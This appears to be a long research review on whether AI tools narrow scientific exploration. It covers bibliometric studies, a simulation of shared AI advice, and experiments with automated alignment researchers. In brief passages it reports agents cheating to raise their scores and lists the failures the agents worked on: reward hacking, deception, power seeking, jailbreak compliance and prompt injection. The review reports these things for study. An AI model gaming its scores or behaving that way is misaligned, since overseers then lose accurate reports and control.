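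The agent's working conditions may also have influenced its choices. In one development run, the instructions limited the agent's own storage, and 7 of 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or duplicate data. In another, which used a different model, Fujimura described the readers as future AI research agents, and 16 of 19 candidates concerned AI behaviour or research practice. Other instructions also changed between these runs, so neither run proves that these conditions influenced the choices.

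Without a human comparison, it is hard to tell how much of this is specific to AI. Five researchers with the same instructions, laptop and deadline might also have settled on the same free satellite data. The researchers would probably have had more varied experience, whereas the final runs all used the same model.

The second model's critique of the top five candidates improved how the agent measured and compared things, but never changed which question the agent chose. This may be because the instructions barred the agent from using the critic's rankings or suggestions for new topics as reasons to accept or reject a question. The critic also came from the same developer as the agent, so it may have been more likely to miss the same things.

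Models from two other developers then reviewed the finished papers and gave them average overall scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. They rated the papers well for correctness but poorly for novelty and generality, and in 19 of 20 reviews they judged that a reader could have partly predicted the main answer from the design. No people have evaluated the papers yet, and Thelwall's results are a reason not to rely too much on scores from models alone.

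### Models that score their own ideas

Fujimura's procedure required the agent to go past its first three ideas, but the agent still returned to the same few technologies. Without such a rule, an agent might stop much sooner, as happened in Fujimura's first development run.

The agent also scored its own questions, and a model that both proposes and ranks ideas may rate them too highly. The same risk could arise in alignment research, where researchers have begun to test AI judgment on safety proposals. Ratings of untested ideas may also be unreliable in general. In earlier research that Fujimura cites, people judged research ideas from language models to be more novel than experts' ideas, but the advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas.

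If a model gives higher scores to text like its own, grant screening could reward applicants who write their proposals with the model that the funder uses to score them. Applicants who found this out would have a strong reason to use that model, and the funder would learn less about their ideas from the text. A funder could test for this before using a model to screen real applications. It could have that model and another one each rewrite the same sample of old proposals without changing the research, then check whether the screening model scores its own versions higher.

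## Does shared AI use narrow what science studies?

Fujimura's agent kept returning to the same satellite data, and its final runs all used the same model. If thousands of scientists rely on similar AI tools, whole fields could converge too. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, looked for this in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. They found that scientists who use AI publish more and are cited more, but papers that use AI cover a narrower range of topics than other papers.

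### Finding the papers that use AI

The sample covers biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to recognize AI use from a paper's title and abstract. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

Twelve experts then labelled 1,320 papers, with three judging each one. Against their labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that use AI with the share of AI papers that the model flags. A random sample of that size would contain only about ten AI papers, so the check either relied on very few of them or used a sample with an unusually high share. In the second case, false alarms could be more common in the full dataset. Mislabelled papers would tend to make the two groups look more alike, though, so they probably don't explain the differences between them.

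Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead a project, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't.

These figures overstate how much AI helps a scientist's career. Someone who writes 100 papers has more chances to use AI in at least one than someone who writes three, so prolific scientists are more likely to be counted as AI users. A fairer comparison matched scientists who had similar citation counts in their first three years, some of whom began using AI in the third. By their tenth year, the AI users were publishing about 10% more papers a year and receiving about 24% more citations. Ambitious scientists therefore still have a good reason to adopt AI, regardless of its effect on the field.

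### Measuring the ground that papers cover

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used a program that turns each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers. These work like coordinates on a map, and papers on similar subjects get similar coordinates. For a batch of $n$ papers with coordinates $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the "knowledge extent" is the distance from the centre of the batch to the paper farthest from it:

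$$c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i,\qquad \mathrm{KE}=\max_{1\le i\le n}\lVert p_i-c\rVert$$

The researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from each field, computed the extent of each set, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. AI papers also had a smaller extent in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

One unusual paper can determine the extent of a whole batch, which makes the measure fragile, although repeated sampling helps. Hao and colleagues also measured entropy, which is higher when papers are spread more evenly across topics, and found that it was lower for AI papers in every discipline.

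*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) points the same way using a different method. The study used a language model to classify the methods in the abstracts of 227 million works. In most fields, the five most common topics' share of AI-based works was about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other works. Part of this gap may come from how databases define topics. Some topics, such as computer vision in medicine, are themselves about AI, so AI papers gather there by definition.

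Both studies miss a lot of AI use. Castro-Torres and colleagues found AI methods in 2.1% of abstracts in the journal PLOS ONE, but in 7.6% of the full texts. Papers that mention AI in the abstract may be those most devoted to it, and papers that use it as a routine tool could be much more varied. A scientist who asks a chatbot which question to study next might not mention it anywhere in the paper, although that kind of use matters most for research agendas.

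### Does AI cause the narrowing?

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, rather than science before and after AI, so it doesn't show that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied", as Hao and colleagues write. Adding 310,957 AI papers to 41 million others doesn't remove any topic from the literature. Science narrows only if the people who wrote the AI papers would otherwise have worked on more varied topics.

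The comparison group also makes some narrowing likely, because papers that share one method will probably cover a narrower range of topics than papers from all other methods combined. Comparing AI papers with papers that share another popular tool, such as electron microscopy, would be more informative.

One explanation is that AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data, because it works best there and the rewards are greatest. Another is that scientists who already work on such topics are the ones who adopt AI. In that case, AI changes how they work but not what they study.

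The evidence fits both explanations. Topics whose papers often mention data tend to have a higher share of AI papers, and this correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 from 2023 onwards. Hao and colleagues also divided topics into ten tiers by how often their papers mention data, and AI papers covered a narrower range than other papers within every tier. So the abundance of data can't be the whole explanation, at least on this rough measure. But scientists who adopt AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. A stronger test would track scientists' topics before and after they adopt AI, and compare them with the topics of similar scientists who don't adopt it.

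It is also unclear how far the result applies to current AI. Only about one in nine of the papers dates from 2023 or later, when language models came into wide use. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern in those papers but describe that analysis as preliminary. Over the whole period, the most common methods counted as AI included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique that predates computers. The study excludes computer science and mathematics because researchers in those fields develop AI methods themselves, so most alignment research would fall outside it.

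### Papers that cite the same work but not each other

Hao and colleagues also examined what happens after a paper comes out. If $n$ later papers cite it, and $k$ pairs of those papers also cite each other, the "follow-on engagement" is

$$\mathrm{EG}=\frac{2k}{n(n-1)}$$

Ten later papers form 45 possible pairs, so nine linked pairs would give an engagement of 20%. Engagement was 22% lower for AI papers than for others. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many researchers gather around a popular paper without building on one another's work.

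They argue this leads to duplicated effort. Among pairs of papers that cite the same work, the closest pairs that don't cite each other are 76.51% closer together than the closest pairs that do. However, the sample contains about ten times as many pairs that don't cite each other as pairs that do, and the closest pair in a larger group tends to be closer by chance.

A more benign explanation for the lower engagement is that AI papers often provide tools that people in many areas use. A vaccine designer and a plant biologist might both cite the same program for predicting protein structures and have no reason to cite each other. Consistent with this, papers that cite an AI paper cover slightly more ground than those that cite other papers, by 3.46% on average. This also means that the narrowness of AI research as a whole doesn't come from each AI paper leading to narrower work.

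### Since language models arrived

If language models were narrowing science quickly, whole fields should have become more uniform since 2022. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, measuring the average difference in terminology between two papers in the same discipline. That difference barely changed in physics and mathematics. Computer science papers became steadily more alike, but this began well before language models and may have slowed slightly since 2021.

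Most of an apparent decline in diversity in health and life sciences came from journals adding more standard text on matters such as licensing and authors' contributions. The decline had looked much steeper after 2022, as critics of AI feared, but most of it disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock terms. Their measure may not detect small changes, because two papers picked at random already have little in common.

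*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields, and found that they had become more exploratory. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022 and well above the earlier trend.

Scientists don't seem to have all moved into the same new area, which would have narrowed science as a whole even if each of them had broadened their own work. In the major fields, papers became more evenly distributed across more than 3,000 topics, and scientists who published outside their own field moved into a wider range of areas.

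It is much less clear that language models are the cause. Zheng and colleagues estimated each author's use of AI from the style of their recent papers. The heavier users already worked across more fields before 2023, and the gap then widened. They suggest that exploratory scientists were more likely to adopt AI and that AI may then have reinforced their tendency to explore, but they don't claim to have shown that it did. The Nature study has the same problem, though it found the opposite result.

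*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a causal test, because it compares how authors' citations change after they start using a language model with how other authors' citations change. Adopters cited 11.9% more books, and the median age of their references fell by about four and a half months. They seem to read, or at least cite, more widely, but that doesn't show that they ask a wider range of questions.

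The results are less encouraging when AI comes up with the ideas. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas with five agent systems and five language models. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same area, and stayed much closer to the starting literature than later human work did. This is better evidence about AI-led agendas than the Nature study, because here the AI systems produced the ideas. But a person would normally choose among such ideas, which could restore some of the variety.

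More capable AI might affect scientists' choices differently. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between existing pieces of knowledge. When AI can fill only small gaps, it makes familiar areas easier to work in, and scientists choose more incremental projects. When it can fill large ones, they choose more novel projects. If Gans is right, the tools of 2026 could have the opposite effect from the one that evidence on 2010 tools suggests.

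### The illusion of exploratory breadth

Scientists might not notice if AI use narrowed what they study. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those that AI tools can test.

When cheap or prestigious methods spread, so do the questions that suit them. For example, when online studies became popular in social science, researchers relied more on self-report measures than on measures of behaviour. It is much easier to ask 2,000 people online whether they would help a stranger than to watch what they do when someone drops a bag of shopping. Studies of behaviour became a smaller part of the literature, though nobody had decided they were less important.

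Messeri and Crockett expect AI to have a similar effect on questions that are hard to quantify, such as those that depend on local context. They compare the result to monoculture farming, where planting a single crop is efficient but leaves the whole field vulnerable to the same disease. Teams that adopt someone else's AI tool also inherit dozens of choices about its data and design, often without knowing it. If one of those choices is wrong, every team using the tool makes the same mistake, and their matching results look like confirmation.

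Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that much of this applies to any popular method. They think AI is a greater risk because it has so many uses and because scientists may trust it as a superhuman colleague. Their article is a conceptual argument and doesn't test whether scientists have this illusion. The Nature study can't test it either, because a paper's position on a map doesn't show what its authors believe they have covered.

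### A simulated community with one adviser

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, used a simulation to study when shared AI advice would harm a research community. Each of its 100 agents represents a research team that has to make 20 yes-or-no decisions, which allow just over a million possible strategies. A team developing a drug, for instance, has to choose a method for screening compounds, an animal for testing them and a way of working with patients.

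We can picture these strategies as points on a landscape, where height represents how well a strategy works. A team climbs by changing its decisions and keeping the changes that help. If the effect of each decision didn't depend on the others, the team could reach the highest peak by settling them one by one. But the best screening method, for example, may depend on which animal the team uses. Such interactions create many smaller peaks, where a team can get stuck because changing any one decision makes its strategy worse.

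In the main version, each team looks at the most successful team it is connected to in about one round in ten, and copies that team's whole strategy if it is better than its own. In the other rounds, it either changes one decision within its own expertise or asks an AI system, which can advise on only 10 of the 20 decisions. An unsuccessful attempt still uses the round. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and compared the results with those of communities that had no AI.

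The first adviser tested gave every team the same advice at any given moment, to copy the 10 relevant decisions of the team doing best. This reduced diversity by 25% on average, measured by how many decisions two teams differed on over the whole run. In Zollman's terms, the community lost some of its transient diversity.

The advice helped only when the problem split fairly cleanly into a half that AI could advise on and a half that it couldn't. In the main version, the value of each decision depended on ten decisions, including itself. When an average of at least eight of those ten were in the same half, advice improved the final results, especially if teams used it in moderation. When seven or fewer were, advice made little difference at best and did harm if teams used it heavily. A fairly small change in the problem's structure therefore removed the benefit, and a real laboratory would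 find it hard to tell whether its own problem split cleanly enough.

The timing of an evaluation matters too. In the first tenth of the rounds, communities with AI were ahead whether each team could explore only 5 decisions by itself (narrow expertise) or 15 (broad expertise). By the end, the communities with narrow expertise kept a small advantage, but those with broad expertise had often fallen behind because they stopped searching when they could still have found better strategies. A funder that judged the AI by its early results would have approved it in both cases.

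### When lost diversity does no harm

Fazelpour and colleagues stress that losing diversity isn't necessarily harmful. In their simulation, diversity fell most when the problem split cleanly into two halves, but in that case the advice improved results and the teams were converging on good solutions. When the halves depended on each other, diversity fell less, but results stagnated or got worse. The amount of diversity lost was therefore a poor measure of the harm.

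The 4.63% contraction in the Nature study should be interpreted with caution because it could reflect useful concentration, harmful concentration or some of each. Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping work can help with replication and lead to practical solutions sooner. Across 252 subfields, they found almost no correlation between a subfield's breadth and how often its papers were cited or how much they disrupted earlier work. They take this as a sign that breadth does no harm, but it also doesn't suggest that breadth helps.

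### Randomized and personalized advice

Fazelpour and colleagues then tested two ways of making the advice less uniform. A randomized adviser picks a team at random from the top tenth and recommends that team's 10 decisions. A personalized adviser looks at all 20 of the asking team's decisions and recommends the one change that would help that team most, among the 10 decisions it can advise on.

| Type of advice | Results when the problem splits cleanly | Results when the halves are tangled | Effect on diversity |
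|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Better, especially with moderate use | Little change, or worse with heavy use | Falls |
| Randomized | Better, even with heavy use | Little change, or worse with heavy use | Falls |
| Personalized | Better, but slightly behind randomized advice when the split is complete | Better | Holds steady or rises slightly with light use |

Randomizing stops everyone from copying the same leader, but the advice still isn't tailored to the team that receives it. A screening method that works with one successful team's animal tests may fail with another team's.

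Personalized advice avoids this problem. To check whether attention to context made the difference, Fazelpour and colleagues tested another adviser. Like the uniform one, it copies all 10 decisions from another team, but it chooses the team whose decisions would work best for the team asking. It did much better than the uniform adviser. Personalized advice also worked better when teams' expertise leaned towards the decisions that AI couldn't advise on, so that people and AI weren't exploring the same half of the problem.

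However, the personalized adviser is highly idealized. It has complete information about how a team works, including habits that real scientists rarely write down, and about the true effect of every change it considers. A real system would have to estimate both. Fazelpour and colleagues tried a version that sometimes recommended a random change, and it did only slightly worse. But the teams in the simulation can tell at once whether a recommendation is an improvement, so bad advice wastes only one round. A real laboratory might spend two years on a bad recommendation before finding out, and might publish the results in the meantime.

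The uniform adviser is unrealistic in the other direction, because it only passes on what the best team is already doing. A real AI system might suggest a method that nobody in the community has tried. So the simulation is better evidence of how shared advice can go wrong than of how often AI will help or harm real scientists.

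## What automated alignment researchers explore when they choose for themselves

In Fazelpour's simulation, research teams lost variety when they all took the same AI advice. AI agents that do the research themselves could converge even without an adviser, because they often run on the same model, read the same papers and see one another's scores. Automated alignment researchers record every method they try, so people can measure how varied the methods are.

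Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two experiments on automated alignment researchers in 2026. In both, the agents that nobody steered converged on a few methods. In the April experiment, a team of agents did better when people gave each one a different starting direction, but in the August experiment, starting directions from experienced researchers made no difference.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

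In the April experiment, reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled the better answer in pairs of chatbot answers, but made many mistakes. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for ways to train a model with 4 billion parameters on such labels.

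The score was the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{accuracy reached}-\text{weak teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels}-\text{weak teacher's accuracy}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets it to 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for a combined 800 hours, which Anthropic says cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

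The setup of the comparison favours the agents. The people only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also send their predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they chose methods partly by how well those methods scored on the test questions.

Testing the methods on data the agents didn't use is more informative. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to mathematics and programming problems, adjusting only the settings. The agents' best method worked on both, and the other worked on mathematics but not programming.

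Wen and colleagues also used Anthropic's production training systems to try a method on Claude Sonnet 4 that had earlier reached a PGR of 0.78. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method relies on the strong model's preferences between answers, which were too weak on the production data to correct the labels. They only asked the model to choose A or B, and they suspect another way of asking could have given a clearer signal. One attempt with one method doesn't rule out that others would transfer, but it means the PGR of 0.97 is not evidence of better production training.

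### How ideas collapsed without starting directions

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent in the directed team got a different and deliberately vague direction, while those in the undirected team chose for themselves. The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher score. The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few types of method, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

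To track this, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use at each step:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of agents working in family $i$. Entropy is zero when every agent works in the same family. The number $2^H$ is easier to picture, because it gives the number of equally popular families that would produce the same entropy. With eight agents, for example:

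| How the eight agents divide | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of families |
|---|---|---|
| All eight in one family | 0 | 1 |
| Seven in one, one in another | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| Six in one, one in each of two others | 1.06 | 2.1 |
| Two in each of four families | 2 | 4 |
| One in each of eight families | 3 | 8 |

The entropy measure depends on how someone groups methods into families. Dividing self-training into three families could raise the entropy without any change in what the agents did. The measure also treats all families as equally different, so a team could have high entropy even if all its methods relied on the same unproven assumption. Spreading work across families does little good in that case, as the example with ten researchers showed.

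The benefit of starting directions is also uncertain, because the comparison used one team of each type. The error bands on the entropy results reflect differences between agents in the same team, so they don't measure how much the result would change with another pair of teams.

The vagueness of the directions seems to have helped. In smaller tests during development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents that used them did much worse. The pool leaned heavily towards a few directions such as self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. An agent with only a vague direction can drop a bad idea after a small experiment and try something else in the same area.

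Agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, and some of their ideas were ones people might not have considered. One method kept only half of the training examples, favouring those whose weak labels fitted the way the strong model already grouped similar examples, and reached a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues therefore question whether agents need research taste, the skill of judging in advance what is worth doing, or just enough diversity. That may be a fair question when a training run takes less than two hours and ends in a score, but relying on diversity instead of judgment takes much longer when each attempt lasts a year.

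### 1,601 methods for ten alignment failures

In the August experiment, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known failures to fix. The failures included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, power seeking, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open-weight models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

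For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature and wrote a shared guide to existing methods. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the guide and a leaderboard, proposed a method, described it in a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then posted the score and the code for the others to use.

Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps would score 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero.

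The best method for each failure closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For all ten failures, the best method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Some of these gains came with losses in other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of about 10 points. The reported methods all lowered the model's instruction-following score, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the ten failures. Anthropic acknowledges that the methods may also have damaged unmeasured abilities.

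The agents were free to choose their methods, but for seven of the ten failures, a single type of training accounted for at least 88% of the methods. For the other three, two types accounted for nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues call this pattern a "method monoculture". On sycophancy, 98% of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other.

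These percentages probably exaggerate how strongly the agents preferred one method. The sycophancy run produced more than 200 methods, but the choices were not independent, because the five agents had the same survey and access to one another's code. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes this point about groups of agents in general, treating each proposal as an outcome of the group's shared history. A second run could have favored a different method.

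The categories were also broad. For privacy violations, one type of training accounted for 96% of methods. But when Chen and colleagues sorted the same methods into privacy-specific families, they found that the agents kept exploring different families until the end of the run.

Some of the convergence was reasonable. The agents switched from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimization about halfway through their work on jailbreaks and overconfident answers, once preference optimization performed better. Computing limits also discouraged some methods. Only 2 of the 1,601 relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which is hard to do in half an hour on one chip.

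### Ideas from 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the failures. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On jailbreaks, for instance, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the best agent method closed 67%.

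Chen and colleagues point out that this is not a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted a plan and could not revise it, while the agents could learn from every score. Each agent result is also the best of about 150 methods, while the human result is the best of one to seven ideas. The top score in a set as large as the agents' is usually partly due to luck.

The scoring rule probably widened the difference, because an untested plan can easily miss one benchmark and score zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

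The human ideas were somewhat more original. Three Claude models rated how surprising each idea was, given the existing literature, on a scale from 1 to 100. Human ideas averaged 42, typical agent ideas 33 and the agents' winning methods 36. If the judges favoured ideas from other Claude models, the true difference would be larger. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (November 2026) compared several ways of generating research ideas and found that fully automated research systems produced the most feasible ones. One of these systems, The AI Scientist, also produced the least original ideas.

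People who read the same literature can converge on similar ideas too. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method used the same basic mechanism, training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without it.

### Starting from a human idea

Chen and colleagues then tested whether these ideas would help the agents. In 30 runs, the agents started from a human idea, which they had to implement faithfully before changing or abandoning it. In another 30 runs, they chose their own direction. The two sets of runs performed about equally well.

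A smaller test on jailbreaks came closer to the April experiment. It ran three types of team seven times each. The agents started with no human idea, one shared idea, or five different ideas, one per agent. All three types did about equally well, with the teams given no human idea slightly ahead.

Giving agents different ideas made their methods more varied, but only briefly. Teams given different ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits across method families, equivalent to about 3.7 equally popular families. Teams that shared an idea began at 1.5 bits, or about 2.8 families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, which is roughly the entropy when ten out of eleven methods belong to the same family.

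This is good evidence that a varied start didn't help on this task. It is only weak evidence about whether lasting variety would have helped, because none of the teams stayed varied.

Chen and colleagues also report that, across the ten main runs, the diversity of the agents' ideas did not correlate with performance. Diversity stayed at about half its maximum and declined slightly while the scores rose. However, they tracked the best score so far, which could not have fallen whatever happened to diversity. A better test would compare teams that differ in how varied their ideas are.

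In an appendix, Chen and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion about exploration from the same runs. They describe the exploratory phase as the productive one, because the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, when many were still trying different approaches. But early progress is normal in almost any search. If you drew 160 random numbers between 0 and 100, the highest of the first 40 would on average be about 98% as large as the highest of all 160.

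### Requiring novelty

Chen and colleagues came closer to testing lasting novelty by adding a filter to the sycophancy and power-seeking runs. A Claude model with web search rated how surprising each proposal was, and the agents could train a model only if the rating was above 60. The agents could resubmit as often as they liked.

| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise rating of the winning method, without and with the filter | 39 and 64 | 42 and 66 |
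| Share of the gap closed, without and with the filter | 23% and 34% | 41% and 41% |
| Effect of the filter on behaviour in a separate audit | Worse, and only slightly better than the original model | Much safer |

The audit used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations that might bring out bad behaviour and a judge model scores the responses. The agents had not optimized their methods for this audit in these runs.

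Results with the filter show that agents can find less obvious methods when they have to, without scoring lower on the benchmarks, but not that those methods are better. On sycophancy, the filter raised the score that the agents could see but worsened the audit result, which is a reason to distrust the higher score.

Each failure had only one filtered run, so chance could explain much of the result. In other sycophancy tests, Chen and colleagues found that scores could vary more between repeated runs under the same conditions than between different conditions, even though several of the differences between conditions were six points or more.

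### Why starting directions helped only once

Wen and colleagues gave each agent a vague area to explore, and the agents stayed spread out. Chen and colleagues gave their agents detailed plans, but the agents soon converged. If directions help by keeping agents apart, one would expect them to help in Wen's experiment but not in Chen's.

The shared literature survey may have led the August agents to converge. All of them started from it, and they could see which methods were performing best. The April agents also had a forum, but their experiment did not begin with a literature survey. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) cites research in which AI agents converged too early because of how they interacted.

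Sharing may still be worth the loss of variety. In single runs on sycophancy, removing the forum and leaderboard lowered the share of the gap closed from 23% to 17%. In runs without internet access, a literature survey raised that share from 21% to 29%. Repeated runs of these tests varied widely, so the results are only suggestive.

The tasks differed as well. Most existing methods for weak-to-strong training had a PGR of only about 0.2, so agents that stuck to familiar ideas had a poor starting point. For sycophancy or jailbreaks, the literature already offered methods that the agents could improve, and convergence does less harm when the obvious approach is a good one. The August agents also ran on a newer model, which may have needed less help.

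The April result may also have been luck, since it came from one team of each type, while the August comparisons used many more runs. These differences all occurred together, so the experiments can't show which mattered most, but it seems most likely that the results differed because the August directions failed to keep the agents apart.

Both experiments also rewarded the best method found so far, which gives agents little reason to explore. Suppose the leading method has closed 60% of the gap, and an agent can almost certainly add one point by refining it. An untried approach has a one-in-ten chance of reaching 80% and otherwise adds nothing, so its expected gain is two points. As with Kitcher's chemists, the team could risk having one member try it, but each agent may still choose the safer improvement.

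The extra points from refinement may not matter much. When Chen and colleagues audited four methods for each of two failures, methods from the middle of the leaderboard did almost as well as the winners. On prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the middle method improved results by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. On deception, the middle method did about as well as the winner.

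### Meta's test of less varied ideas

A study at Meta tested the effect of variety more directly, though not on alignment. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) examined 11,000 attempts by AI agents at 75 machine-learning competitions. They measured how varied the types of model were that each agent planned to build in its first few ideas, using entropy.

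Agents with more varied plans won more medals, but this could be because better language models both plan more widely and write better code. The agents fell into two clusters, and the agents running on stronger models had more varied plans and more medals.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment on 22 of the competitions, with ten runs of each and the same language model throughout. The normal instructions asked the agent for a different approach each time, while the altered ones asked for similar ideas. Agents used no more than two types of model in their first five ideas on 40% of tasks with the normal instructions and 70% with the altered ones.

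The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points for one agent design and 8.4 for the other. About half of the decline came from two competitions on text normalization. The less varied agents repeatedly tried to use the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. Agents with normal instructions sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try.

In those competitions, variety helped the agents because they might be unable to carry out any one plan. That benefit should shrink as agents get better at coding. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect variety to remain useful for avoiding putting all their effort into an unproductive direction, but say this is hard to test while agents still struggle to implement their ideas.

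The experiment's altered instructions also removed a request to make the ideas progressively more complex, so less variety may not be the only cause of the decline. The researchers only reduced variety below its normal level, so their results don't show that agents would improve if they explored more widely than they already do.

This helps reconcile the Meta result with the August experiment. Chen and colleagues tried to add variety at the start of a long search, in which a team could test about 150 methods and recover from a poor beginning. An agent with 24 hours for a competition has fewer chances to recover if it spends most of them on a model it can't get to work.

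### What people decided beforehand

In both Anthropic experiments, people chose the problem and the measure of success, and the agents chose only the methods. People picked problems whose solutions a computer could score, which gives agents quick feedback. Neither experiment therefore shows which alignment problems agents would choose to work on. Human ideas didn't improve the August results, but those ideas were methods for a given benchmark, so the result doesn't show that people's judgment about which problems matter adds nothing.

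The measure used to score the agents strongly affected what they found. Chen and colleagues ran three more teams on jailbreaks and scored each on a single benchmark, different for each team. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the winning methods made almost no difference, on average, to the refusal benchmarks that the team had not seen. Agents in both Anthropic experiments also sometimes tried to raise their scores by cheating.

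Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. If they are right, people who let AI systems choose the methods will still have to make most of the difficult decisions.

The agents had even less freedom in the experiment with the most promising result for production use. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, but let it create only training data, not new training methods. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, the agent was optimizing for this audit, while Anthropic's full training had to cover much more than ten failures.

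Chen and colleagues also ran twelve agents for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, scoring all ten safety problems at once. The highest-scoring method reached 48%, more than twice the 22% of the best method the team accepted. The team rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests, which they had set up a check for before the agents started.

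## What AI-led prioritization of alignment research would neglect

People chose the problems in both of Anthropic's experiments, so nobody has yet seen which alignment problems AI agents would choose. We can still make a reasonable guess at what they would neglect, based on what current systems do well, how developers train them and what they learn from. The fair comparison is with the agenda people have set, which is itself lopsided.

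### The agenda people have set

The consultancy Arb Research publishes a *Shallow review of technical AI safety* each year. The 2025 edition organizes about 800 links from a year of papers, forum posts and social media. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry. They try to include early ideas but admit that "in general we fail and mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone could already write a paper about.

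Effort is uneven even within that legible work. By the review's rough estimate, more than 500 full-time staff at AI companies work on "iterative alignment", adjusting a model's behaviour by further training on its outputs. The review lists many assumptions behind this approach, including that alignment is easier to achieve than the relevant capabilities and that models cannot easily deceive people without practice. If those assumptions are wrong, much of the field's labour is misdirected. Another entry in the review covers the search for good, overlooked ideas, but only empirical ones.

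In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists which areas of technical work on AI reliability and security deserve more money. They divided the work into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew, and 53 did. The raters scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability, and the survey ranked areas by the product of the two averages. Practical evaluation and monitoring ranked above theory. Six of the top ten areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities.

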